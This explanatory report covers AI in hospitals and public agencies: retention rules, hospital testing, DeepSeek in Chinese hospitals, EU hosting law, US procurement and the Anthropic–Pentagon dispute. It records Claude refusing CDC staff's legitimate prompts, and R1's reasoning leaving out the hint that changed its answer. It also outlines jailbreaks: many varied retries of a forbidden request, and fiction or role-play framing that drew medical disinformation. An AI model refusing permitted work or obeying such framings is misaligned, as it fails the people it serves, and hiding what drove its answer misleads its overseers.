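### Zero retention and the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that hospitals using the company's HIPAA-ready service could still send patient data to Fable 5. Hospitals that insisted on zero retention, which HIPAA does not require, had to use an older or less capable Claude model.

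Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works. Software that checks each request and then discards it may detect nothing alarming in any of them. Someone with a hospital's stolen password could likewise spread an attack over several accounts.

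OpenAI accepted the same technical point in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) but proposed a different solution. Under its Private Safety Processing, announced on 19 August, the customer stores the text and automated systems look for patterns across it. OpenAI learns the type and severity of an alert without seeing the conversation. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes this as an immediate way for OpenAI to compete with Anthropic.

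Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. Under the new system, customers will be able to store the logs in their own cloud accounts and review the alerts themselves. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default, with temporary zero retention for eligible customers while Anthropic introduced the new system.

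Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that when the logs move to the customer's cloud, the customer also has to staff the queue of alerts. If a hospital sends 20,000 requests a day and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000, somebody has to review 20 false alarms, which takes more than three hours a day at ten minutes each. Hospital staff also routinely discuss poisons, infections and overdoses, so a hospital's false alarm rate could be higher than a bank's.

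### Medical errors that a provider would miss anyway

AI providers monitor conversations mostly for misuse such as cyberattacks, and it is easy to overestimate how much this helps medical safety. A company that stores a conversation about chest pain does not know if the patient has a heart attack two days later. It could notice that its model contradicted a well-known guideline, but it usually could not tell that an answer that seemed reasonable was wrong for this patient.

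The hospital can find out, because it has the later records. To use them, it needs a log of the model's input, output, version and instructions, along with the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome. OpenAI's guide makes customers responsible for monitoring their own users. OpenAI offers enterprise customers logs that they can connect to their own compliance tools, but the hospital has to add the medical outcome itself.

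One hospital may see too few cases to notice a rare error. If a model makes a particular mistake once in 2,000 cases, a hospital with 500 cases a month will see it about three times a year, probably with different doctors. Across 200 such hospitals, it would happen about 50 times a month. Zero retention by the AI provider removes one place where somebody might connect these cases. Hospitals could instead report errors to a shared body without sending the full records, but a business associate agreement doesn't oblige them to.

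Logs also affect what patients can learn. HIPAA gives patients access to records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them. OpenAI's guide forbids hospitals from maintaining such records in its services, so the hospital has to save any relevant output in its own system. If a doctor reads a recommendation and nobody saves it, the patient may never know that it influenced their treatment.

### Deleting data and keeping logs

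European hospitals face two duties that seem to conflict. The GDPR requires them to delete personal data once they no longer need it, while the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations using these systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

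A 30-day log at an AI company would be too short for this purpose, because the company would normally have deleted the conversation by the time a patient complained four months after an emergency department gave them a low priority. The hospital can satisfy both laws by keeping its own restricted log, with a stated purpose and a deletion date, and arranging zero retention with the model's developer. The Act doesn't require the log to contain the patient's entire file, though a log without the relevant inputs may be useless for investigating a mistake.

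The EU AI Act's logging requirement takes effect with its other high-risk duties, in December 2027 at the earliest. HIPAA has no equivalent rule requiring an American hospital to keep a language model's answers for six months. When the hospital's contract with OpenAI ends, the company must certify on request that it has returned or destroyed all patient data, so the hospital needs to have saved any records it wants to keep.

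### What hospitals use and how often they test it

The eight customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare show that large hospital systems will sign with a frontier developer, but not how many doctors use the product or for what. Better figures exist for older predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient's return to hospital.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79 per cent had models from the company that supplied their health record software. That company already handles the hospital's patient data under an agreement, so buying its model avoids a new privacy review. Convenience could explain the 79 per cent just as well, because the model is already built into the software that doctors use.

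Among hospitals with predictive models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. These groups made up about 40 and 29 per cent of all American hospitals, respectively. Richer hospitals were more likely to test. A later federal survey found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose to 71 per cent in 2024 and that testing had also become more common.

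A hospital's own tests can show that a model performs worse than its developer reported. Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The developer had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while flagging 18 per cent of all patients.

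Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) used data on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients to test for racial bias in a model that selected patients for extra care. The model predicted future medical costs as a substitute for illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

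HIPAA does little to prevent tests like these, because it lets a hospital use its own records to assess the quality of care without asking each patient for permission. Most hospitals already record age, sex and race, although often with gaps and mistakes. This puts them in a much better position than the British employers who had to collect ethnicity through an optional survey. The low rate of bias testing in 2023 was therefore probably due more to a lack of money and expertise than to privacy law.

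Hospitals can't test chatbots they don't know their staff are using. Wolters Kluwer Health surveyed more than 500 people working at American hospitals and health systems in December 2025. Over 40 per cent knew of colleagues who used AI tools without approval, and nearly 20 per cent had done so themselves. The company sells approved alternatives, so it benefits from concern about the problem. Using an unapproved tool also doesn't necessarily mean entering patient data. But the survey may undercount people's own unapproved use, because they may be reluctant to admit breaking their employer's rules.

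According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that many doctors turned to their own tools because their employers were too slow to introduce AI. If that is right, a hospital that spends a year negotiating a contract may protect patient privacy less during that time than one that quickly signs a standard agreement. It would also have no logs from that year to identify patients who received bad advice.

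## Hospitals that run open-weight models on their own machines

A hospital can avoid sending patient data to an AI company by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own servers. Hundreds of Chinese hospitals did this in 2025 with models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 that January under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Hospitals in Europe can do the same, but they can also use some American frontier models through European data centres.

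### How widely Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek

The first of China's leading hospitals installed DeepSeek on 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and social media accounts of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals. By late June they had found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals, including 37 deployments from the first month.

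*Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports that more than 830 Chinese hospitals had announced an installation by June 2025. More than half were tertiary, the top tier of the Chinese system. The total is roughly 2 per cent of China's approximately 38,000 hospitals.

Many of the announced uses could affect treatment. Of the 58 deployments, 60 per cent were meant to help with diagnosis and 40 per cent with choosing treatments or drugs. Half helped to write clinical documents, and nearly half to arrange appointments. Chinese rules require a doctor to make the final diagnosis and forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically, which Utah now allows in limited cases.

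Doctors may not use a system that their hospital has announced. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, and 43 per cent said their institution had DeepSeek. But 80 per cent had never used it for clinical documentation, though some of them may have used it for other tasks. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

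No comparable count exists for late 2026. *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (China Daily, 2026) reports that more hospitals are developing their own language models, but China Daily is a state newspaper with little reason to dwell on failures.

### Why they chose it

Data law better explains where the hospitals ran the model than which model they ran. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, looked at China's 20 top-ranked hospitals in early 2025. Fourteen ran their models locally, and none of the others reported using a cloud. The researchers attribute the local deployment partly to policy requirements and partly to the difficulty of removing patients' identities from records.

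Those requirements predated 2025. China's personal information law, which treats medical data as sensitive, took effect in 2021, and hospitals could have downloaded earlier open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Most leading hospitals that adopted DeepSeek did so within weeks of R1's release, so something about the model must have influenced their decision.

Doctors mostly cite quality and convenience. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, asked 350 critical care doctors to rank their reasons for using generative AI more since January 2025. Better Chinese models received 37 per cent of the weighted score, easier access, including lower cost, 32 per cent, data security and compliance 6 per cent, and institutional policy 2 per cent. Hospital managers would probably rank compliance higher because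 they have to answer for data breaches.

Limited access to American models also mattered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer theirs in mainland China, so Chinese data law didn't turn many hospitals away from American frontier models. In December 2024, before R1 was released, about 90 per cent of the critical care doctors who used generative AI already relied mainly on Chinese models.

The state encouraged adoption but did not require it. In November 2024 health authorities published a list of 84 possible uses of AI. Wang and Zhou found no basis for a widely repeated claim that the government had ordered every tertiary hospital to adopt AI by 2025. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals were also competing with one another and didn't want to seem behind the times.

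### Different models called DeepSeek

Hospitals use the name "DeepSeek" for models that differ greatly in size. Besides the 20 leading hospitals, Lv and colleagues looked at ten hospitals of various levels. The first column gives model size in billions of parameters. One hospital ran two versions.

| Version | Estimated cost per year | Hospitals running it |
|---|---|---|
| 32B | 100,000–300,000 yuan | 5 |
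| 70B | 400,000–1 million yuan | 4 |
| 671B | At least 2 million yuan | 2 |

Only the largest version is R1 itself. DeepSeek made the smaller ones by training other companies' open-weight models on R1's answers. The 70B version is based on Meta's Llama, so some Chinese hospitals are running a modified American model.

Even a hospital with the largest version of R1 may not have quite the model that researchers tested. At one byte per parameter, that version takes up 671 gigabytes. Lv and colleagues suggest running it on eight A100 chips, as do Chang, Xu and Wei (2025) in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*. Together, those chips hold at most 640 gigabytes, so a hospital using them would have to compress the model further, which can change its answers.

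A published score for R1 is therefore weak evidence about a particular hospital's system. For more than half of the deployments Jiang and colleagues found, the version was not disclosed.

### Warnings from doctors and the hospitals' own tests

In April 2025 a group including Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, warned in the medical journal JAMA that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek too fast. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reports their concern that the model can produce plausible but false statements and that doctors may come to rely on them. More cautious doctors must check its output with little time. They also warned that running the model locally makes each hospital responsible for security, which many are poorly equipped to handle.

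The hospitals published little to answer these concerns. They said they had tested the system first for 21 of the 58 deployments, and published results for 13. None of the hospitals explained which cases it had used or how it had calculated the scores. They mentioned risks for only five deployments.

Hospitals reported 90 to 100 per cent accuracy in diagnosis, while independent studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with a reference answer found 62 to 89 per cent. The gap doesn't prove that the hospitals exaggerated, because they may have tested easier cases or narrower tasks. The independent studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases. A model that gets 19 of 21 cases right could have a true accuracy between about 71 and 97 per cent.

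Some hospitals may have run careful tests without publishing them. But those that installed DeepSeek in February had only weeks to do so.

Chang and colleagues, neurosurgeons in Beijing, argue for local deployment, saying that patient data stays in the hospital, that the licence lets hospitals adapt the model, and that doctors can read its reasoning to judge whether a conclusion is sound. The last argument is the weakest, because in the experiments with hints described earlier, R1's reasoning usually left out the hint that had changed its answer.

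There is still little good evidence on either side. Zhang (2026) reviewed the research on DeepSeek in medicine and found that most studies were low-quality and based on simulations, and few were randomised trials.

If a locally run model contributes to a misdiagnosis, Wang and Zhou expect the hospital and its doctors to be liable more often than the developer. That liability should encourage hospitals to test their systems, but no Chinese court appears to have decided such a case by the time they wrote. They found that several widely shared reports of lawsuits over AI misdiagnosis were made up.

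### Open-weight and frontier models on real patient records

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison so far. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, they used records from ten Chinese hospitals to test seven models. They gave the models doctors' admission notes with the diagnosis removed, and compared the models' diagnoses with ones that specialists had checked. They also asked the models questions about discharge summaries and tried to make them produce medical disinformation. The table shows the two best models.

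| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o with reasoning, through Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 64% | 64% |
| Extracting facts | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Summarising | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| Drawing clinical inferences | 85% | 87% |
| Produced disinformation | 98% | 70% |

The diagnosis scores are based on 47 cases, so either model's true accuracy could be from about 50 to 76 per cent. The researchers also translated the records into English first, which may have removed any advantage DeepSeek has in Chinese.

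The difference in the last row is large enough to take seriously. The researchers asked each model to write a convincing defence of a false or doubtful claim, such as that smoking is healthy. If it refused, they said the text was for a story or told the model to play a doctor who believed the claim. Few doctors would make such requests at work, but a patient might tell a hospital's chatbot about a false belief and get an article supporting it.

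The study used DeepSeek's online service, so it doesn't show how a hospital's own copy would behave. A local copy doesn't include any filters the developer applies to the online service, so the hospital has to add its own.

Research on clinical performance also lags far behind model releases. Yang and colleagues chose their models in February 2025, and their results appeared in November 2026. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) compared R1 with Google's much newer Gemini 3, so their results are little help in judging how far the best open-weight models now trail the frontier. A hospital choosing between current models will have to test them on its own records.

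Even a test with current models would leave out much of what doctors do. Yang and colleagues excluded cases in which the diagnosis depended on images or later laboratory results, and they dropped three admission notes that were too unclear. On a ward, a doctor has to work with an unclear note, ask the patient another question, and decide whether to treat now or wait for a result. Nobody in the study received treatment based on a model's answer, so the study can't show whether either model would improve patients' health.

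### European hosting rules and American models

German hospitals that treat publicly insured patients may use a cloud service for health data only if it has a C5 attestation. C5 is a catalogue of security criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, including criteria for encryption, access control and the response to attacks. Since July 2025, the law has generally required a "type 2" attestation, for which an auditor checks that the security measures worked over several months. A type 1 attestation covers only the design of those measures on a particular date.

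France requires companies that host health data for hospitals to hold a certificate called HDS. Since May 2026, all certified hosts have had to store the data within the European Economic Area and disclose any access from outside it. A French hospital that keeps its data on its own machines doesn't need the certificate, and the cloud rules normally don't apply to a German hospital that does the same.

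These rules do not exclude frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have German attestations and French certificates for many of their cloud services, and they sell access to frontier models from European data centres. Hospitals can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, Anthropic's through Amazon or Google, and Gemini through Google. A hospital has to check that the attestation or certificate covers the particular service, and that its requests stay in Europe, because some cheaper options send them to whichever region has spare capacity.

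An audit takes a much larger share of a small European supplier's revenue than of Microsoft's. The rules may therefore favour American frontier models over a local company's specialised model. As with HIPAA, neither the attestation nor the certificate involves checking medical accuracy.

The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if the data is on a server in Europe. A hospital that considers this risk unacceptable can run an open-weight model on its own machines or on machines rented from a European cloud company.

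If the data goes to the United States, the hospital needs a legal basis for the transfer. The simplest is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. In 2023, the European Commission decided that American companies that join it protect data adequately. The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new framework, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice.

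The General Court judged the framework as it stood in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump removed members of a US oversight board that the framework partly relies on, so its future is less secure than the ruling suggests. If the Court of Justice struck it down, many European organisations could switch to standard contract clauses, but German hospitals would have to keep cloud-held health data in Europe, because German law allows such data to be processed elsewhere only in countries whose data protection the Commission has recognised as adequate.

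### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights

Several privacy regulators have restricted DeepSeek's online service, which sends users' questions to servers in China. In January 2025 Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told it that European law did not apply to them. The regulator had given OpenAI the same order in 2023. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from February until April 2025. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China would have protection equivalent to the EU's.

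These objections do not apply to a copy of the weights on a hospital's server. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send anything to China by themselves. The software that runs them could, so a careful hospital blocks that software's outgoing connections. The hospital still can't read the weights to find out what false or slanted material the model has learned.

A doctor who pastes a patient's record into DeepSeek's app gets none of this protection, even if the hospital has its own copy. Zhou and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the critical care doctors they surveyed used generative AI by December 2025, but fewer than half of the respondents to Liu and colleagues' survey had DeepSeek at their institution. The surveys covered different people, and some institutions have other models, but many doctors are probably using public services.

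### A Brussels hospital that hosts its own model

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on its own server. Doctors open it inside the patient record system. It can summarise a patient's history, find test results, suggest diagnoses and draft notes, and it lists the documents it used.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) explain in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that the hospital hosts medical applications itself because outside services did not allow enough customisation and validation. Its data protection impact assessment confirmed that no patient data would leave its on-site systems. The GDPR made self-hosting attractive, but the hospital's stated reason was control over the model. The hospital was willing to use an American cloud for work that involved no patient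 data, and it keeps its internal guidelines with Microsoft.

The server cost $400,000. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the assistant, or about 94 a day. If use stayed at that level and the server lasted five years, it would cost about $2.30 per conversation, before electricity and staff. The true hardware cost per conversation is lower because the server also does other work. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model on hardware costing less than $50,000.

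The hospital notified Belgium's medicines agency that the assistant was a medical device made in-house. It also prepared well in advance for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Those duties will not apply to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Legance's *What’s at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

In a pilot with 28 doctors, users rated only 47 of the 815 assistant answers they could rate, 22 of them negatively. They complained that the assistant missed pathology reports and misread parts of a bleeding-risk score. One answer correctly stated that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient, although this appeared nowhere in the record.

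Errors can be more common than complaints. If 1 per cent of the 815 answers had contained a serious mistake, there would have been about eight. Users rated 5.8 per cent of answers overall, and at that rate the hospital could have expected to hear about less than one of the eight. Doctors may be more likely to report serious mistakes, but only if they notice them. Feedback fell further after the pilot, and Griot and colleagues concluded that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

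Privacy also limited what the team could learn. To protect patients' anonymity, the researchers sorted the pilot's conversations by title and first message, without looking at the model's answers. They could see that a quarter of the conversations concerned possible diagnoses, but they couldn't tell how often the model's suggestions were right.

### What a hospital gains and takes on

The main safety advantage of self-hosting is that the model changes only when the hospital decides. Saint-Luc tests a new version on medical exam questions and its own tasks, then lets selected doctors try it before releasing it to everyone.

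Such a test can reveal problems that don't show up in an average score. For example, a hospital might run its old and new models on the same 500 past cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 405 | 25 |
| Old model wrong | 35 | 35 |

The new model gets 440 cases right and the old one 430, but the new one gets 25 cases wrong that the old one got right. If several of those 25 are missed heart attacks, the hospital should keep the old version until it understands why the new one missed them. A hospital that uses a frontier model through the cloud can often stay on a fixed version for a while, but the developer eventually withdraws it.

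Self-hosting matters less for record-keeping, because a hospital that uses a cloud model can also keep most of the logs it needs to trace medical errors.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines takes on work that a frontier developer would otherwise share. It has to filter harmful answers, fix security flaws in the surrounding software and decide when the model has become too old. No provider monitors for attacks or misuse. Because anyone can download open weights anonymously, a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may not know which hospitals to warn.

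Saint-Luc had lawyers, security staff and a network of interested doctors to help with this work. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* points out that many smaller institutions lack strong cybersecurity, so moving patient data from a cloud to their own machines may make it less safe. Lv and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that develops medical AI with hospitals, recommend cloud services for community health centres and many smaller hospitals. According to People's Daily's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026), community health centres are now introducing assistants that write medical records and screen for medication risks, partly because they are short of staff.

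## Government purchasing rules and the models public bodies can use

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the largest hospital system in the United States. The VA must protect patient data like any other hospital system, but it is also a federal agency, so government purchasing rules limit which AI services its doctors can use at work. The same rules apply to agencies that pay benefits, insure mortgages or hire staff.

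### How a frontier model reaches an American agency

A cloud service normally needs a FedRAMP security authorisation before federal staff can put government data into it. The supplier rates the service Low, Moderate or High according to how much harm would follow if someone leaked, altered or blocked the data. An independent assessor checks the security controls for that level, and the supplier must keep reporting on them afterwards. Other agencies can reuse the assessment, but each must still accept the risk of using the service.

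For years, a supplier usually needed an agency to sponsor its application. New companies struggled to find one, because agencies prefer services they can use immediately. A faster process called FedRAMP 20x removes this requirement, according to *AI in Action* (2025) by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing and runs FedRAMP. The process was still a trial, and FedRAMP (2025) expected its second pilot phase to last until 31 March 2026.

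In August 2025 GSA (2025) gave priority to conversational AI services. To qualify, a service had to be in demand within government, appear on GSA's main purchasing schedule and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. According to FedRAMP, it had the required features for large organisations, kept customers' data separate and had attracted demand from more than five major agencies. None of these conditions concerns the accuracy of the model's answers.

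Even the fast route took months. OpenAI planned to get its Low authorisation by early November 2025, but at the end of December GSA still expected to complete the first three AI authorisations at that level in January. OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorisation on 27 April, eight months after GSA opened the route. Anthropic's Claude had already reached the High level in June 2025.

GSA also negotiates prices for the whole government. MeriTalk lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the AI companies that agreed to give agencies discounts in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for a year's access, and Google charged 47 cents. At those prices an agency has little financial reason to consider a scorecard or a specialised model, at least until the discounts end.

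### What agencies must do before a high-impact use

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda that set requirements for agencies that are not in FedRAMP. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21's main duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists access to credit, employment, insurance, housing and education among the subjects covered. Health uses include diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance, according to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*. National security systems are exempt, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*.

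Suppose an agency wants a frontier model to read disability claims and recommend which to refuse. Before it relies on those recommendations, it must:

- test the system in conditions close to real use;
- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs, and have someone outside the project review it;
- arrange to monitor the results, train the staff and make sure a person can step in;
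- give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate; and
- ask users and the public for feedback.

The agency can't avoid these duties by having a clerk approve each recommendation, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The memorandum is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in this respect, but its enforcement is weaker because a claimant can't normally sue an agency for ignoring a budget office memorandum and would have to contest the refusal itself through the ordinary benefits appeal.

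The term "principal basis" is also open to dispute. An agency could say that the model's recommendation was one of several factors its staff considered, much as New York City employers can avoid the audit rule by giving a score slightly less weight.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a duty for a particular use, but must explain in writing why complying would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency must publish its waivers and report them to the budget office, and it must stop any use that neither complies nor has a waiver, according to the law firm Wiley in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which is an obvious conflict of interest.

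Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. That put the deadline at 3 April 2026, so these duties have applied in full for only eight months. Outsiders may also learn little from the documents, because an agency can truthfully record that it tested a system without publishing how many valid claims the system would have refused.

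Under M-25-22, agencies can keep testing an AI system after buying it. Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance and risks, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Since December 2025, a further memorandum has required contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. These terms cover the model's answers, and a supplier can meet them without showing how often the model misjudges disability claims.

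### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had approved two general-purpose chat tools, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT, for use with patients' health information. In January 2026 the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, warned that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks these tools posed to patients. The officials in charge of AI had not involved the department's patient safety centre. The inspector general published the warning before finishing the review and did not report that any patient had been harmed.

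It is unclear whether the high-impact duties cover a tool like VA GPT. Its output is hardly the principal basis for a decision when a doctor asks it to shorten a long record and then reads the record anyway, but it probably is when the doctor asks which drug to prescribe. The department approves the tool only once, even though the same doctor may use it both ways within minutes.

The VA's older system, REACH VET, is much easier to evaluate. Since 2017 the VA has used this statistical model to identify the patients at highest risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Because the model has one purpose and produces a list of names, researchers could track what happened to those patients. They found that the patients kept more appointments and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but found no difference in deaths from suicide. To study a chat tool the same way, researchers would first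 need records of what doctors used it for and what they did with the answers.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was already using the ordinary commercial version of Claude when it discovered that the model refused some of its staff's prompts, probably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble attempts at misuse. Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement so that the agency could do its work. An afternoon of testing with the staff's real questions would probably have revealed the refusals, which a security assessment would have missed.

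### The ban on Claude

By early 2026 Claude had the highest FedRAMP authorisation, a central purchasing deal and a defence contract worth up to $200 million. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, for a reason unrelated to how well Claude read medical records or benefit claims.

The dispute began when the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both sides' arguments appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

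The government argues that the military, acting within the law, should decide how to use what it buys, and that no supplier should have a veto. Officials said that Anthropic had suggested the department call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. They also argued that the department has to trust a language model's maker because nobody can fully inspect the model, and that the department could no longer trust Anthropic not to alter Claude to suit the company's views.

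Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also said it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department was running it, and the government did not rebut this.

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She noted that the government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

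Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a separate law on supply chain security. The vote was two to one. The law defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that manipulation requires no bad motive, while Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant hostile acts carried out by deception.

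CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could make an ordinary licence condition count as a security risk. It has an interest in saying so, but Judge Henderson made much the same point. The concern also applies outside the military. Forbidding customers to use a model for tasks it can't do reliably is a safety precaution, and developers have a reason to leave it out of their licences if it could lose them government contracts.

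On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts this law covers, while the California ruling protects the company's business with civilian agencies. That protection may not last, because the government had already appealed against an earlier order in the California case.

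### What happened at civilian agencies

Agencies with no part in the military dispute acted within days. GSA removed Claude from USAi, its platform for testing several developers' models. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, the Treasury ended all use of it, and the health department began disabling its Claude accounts and told staff to look for alternatives. The VA suspended Claude on 3 March pending further guidance. A contractor working for the Food and Drug Administration replaced Claude with a competitor's model.

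Judge Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, 27 days after the president announced it. By April, Anthropic could again work with agencies other than the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. But the judge left agencies free to choose other suppliers by lawful means, so some may never have gone back to using Anthropic's models.

In the orders and notices the court describes, agencies cited the president's instruction rather than mistakes Claude had made in their work. A sudden ban can make decisions worse even if the replacement model is equally good, because agencies have no time to test it on their own cases and adjust their instructions to it.

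The government may legitimately refuse to buy from a company it distrusts, and a supplier that really could tamper with a model would be dangerous in a hospital as well as in a war. But the evidence in this case was weak. The entire justification was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after the president had announced the ban.

### Microsoft's contracts with European public bodies

In Europe, data protection authorities have mostly changed the terms on which public bodies buy software rather than the supplier. The clearest case is the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 office software. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, began investigating it in 2021.

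In March 2024 the Supervisor found that the Commission's contract with Microsoft did not specify clearly enough which personal data the company could collect and why. The Commission had also failed to ensure proper protection for data sent outside the European Economic Area. The Supervisor gave it until 9 December 2024 to stop the unlawful transfers and fix the other violations.

The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft changed the contract. Microsoft may now process the data only on documented instructions and for specified purposes, and may send it only to listed countries. Other EU institutions that buy under the same agreement can benefit from these terms. The improvement took four years, during which the Commission kept using the software.

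Nobody in that case tested an AI system, but the contract still matters for AI because Microsoft sells its assistant, Copilot, as part of the same package. A public body that already uses Microsoft for email and documents has a strong practical reason to choose Copilot over a better model from a company it would still have to vet.

In December 2024, SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, published a data protection impact assessment of the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. It identified four high risks, and SURF advised its members not to use the product yet. Microsoft had not explained clearly enough what data it collected about users, and it gave incomplete answers when people asked for their data. Copilot could also produce false information about people, which users might believe.

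Microsoft made changes, and in September 2025 SURF lowered its risk rating. Two medium risks remained: Copilot could still get personal information wrong, and Microsoft kept some diagnostic data for 18 months. SURF now advised its members to be cautious instead of telling them to wait. Any university that followed SURF's advice had delayed its purchase by about nine months, and SURF had obtained changes that a single university could hardly have demanded from Microsoft.

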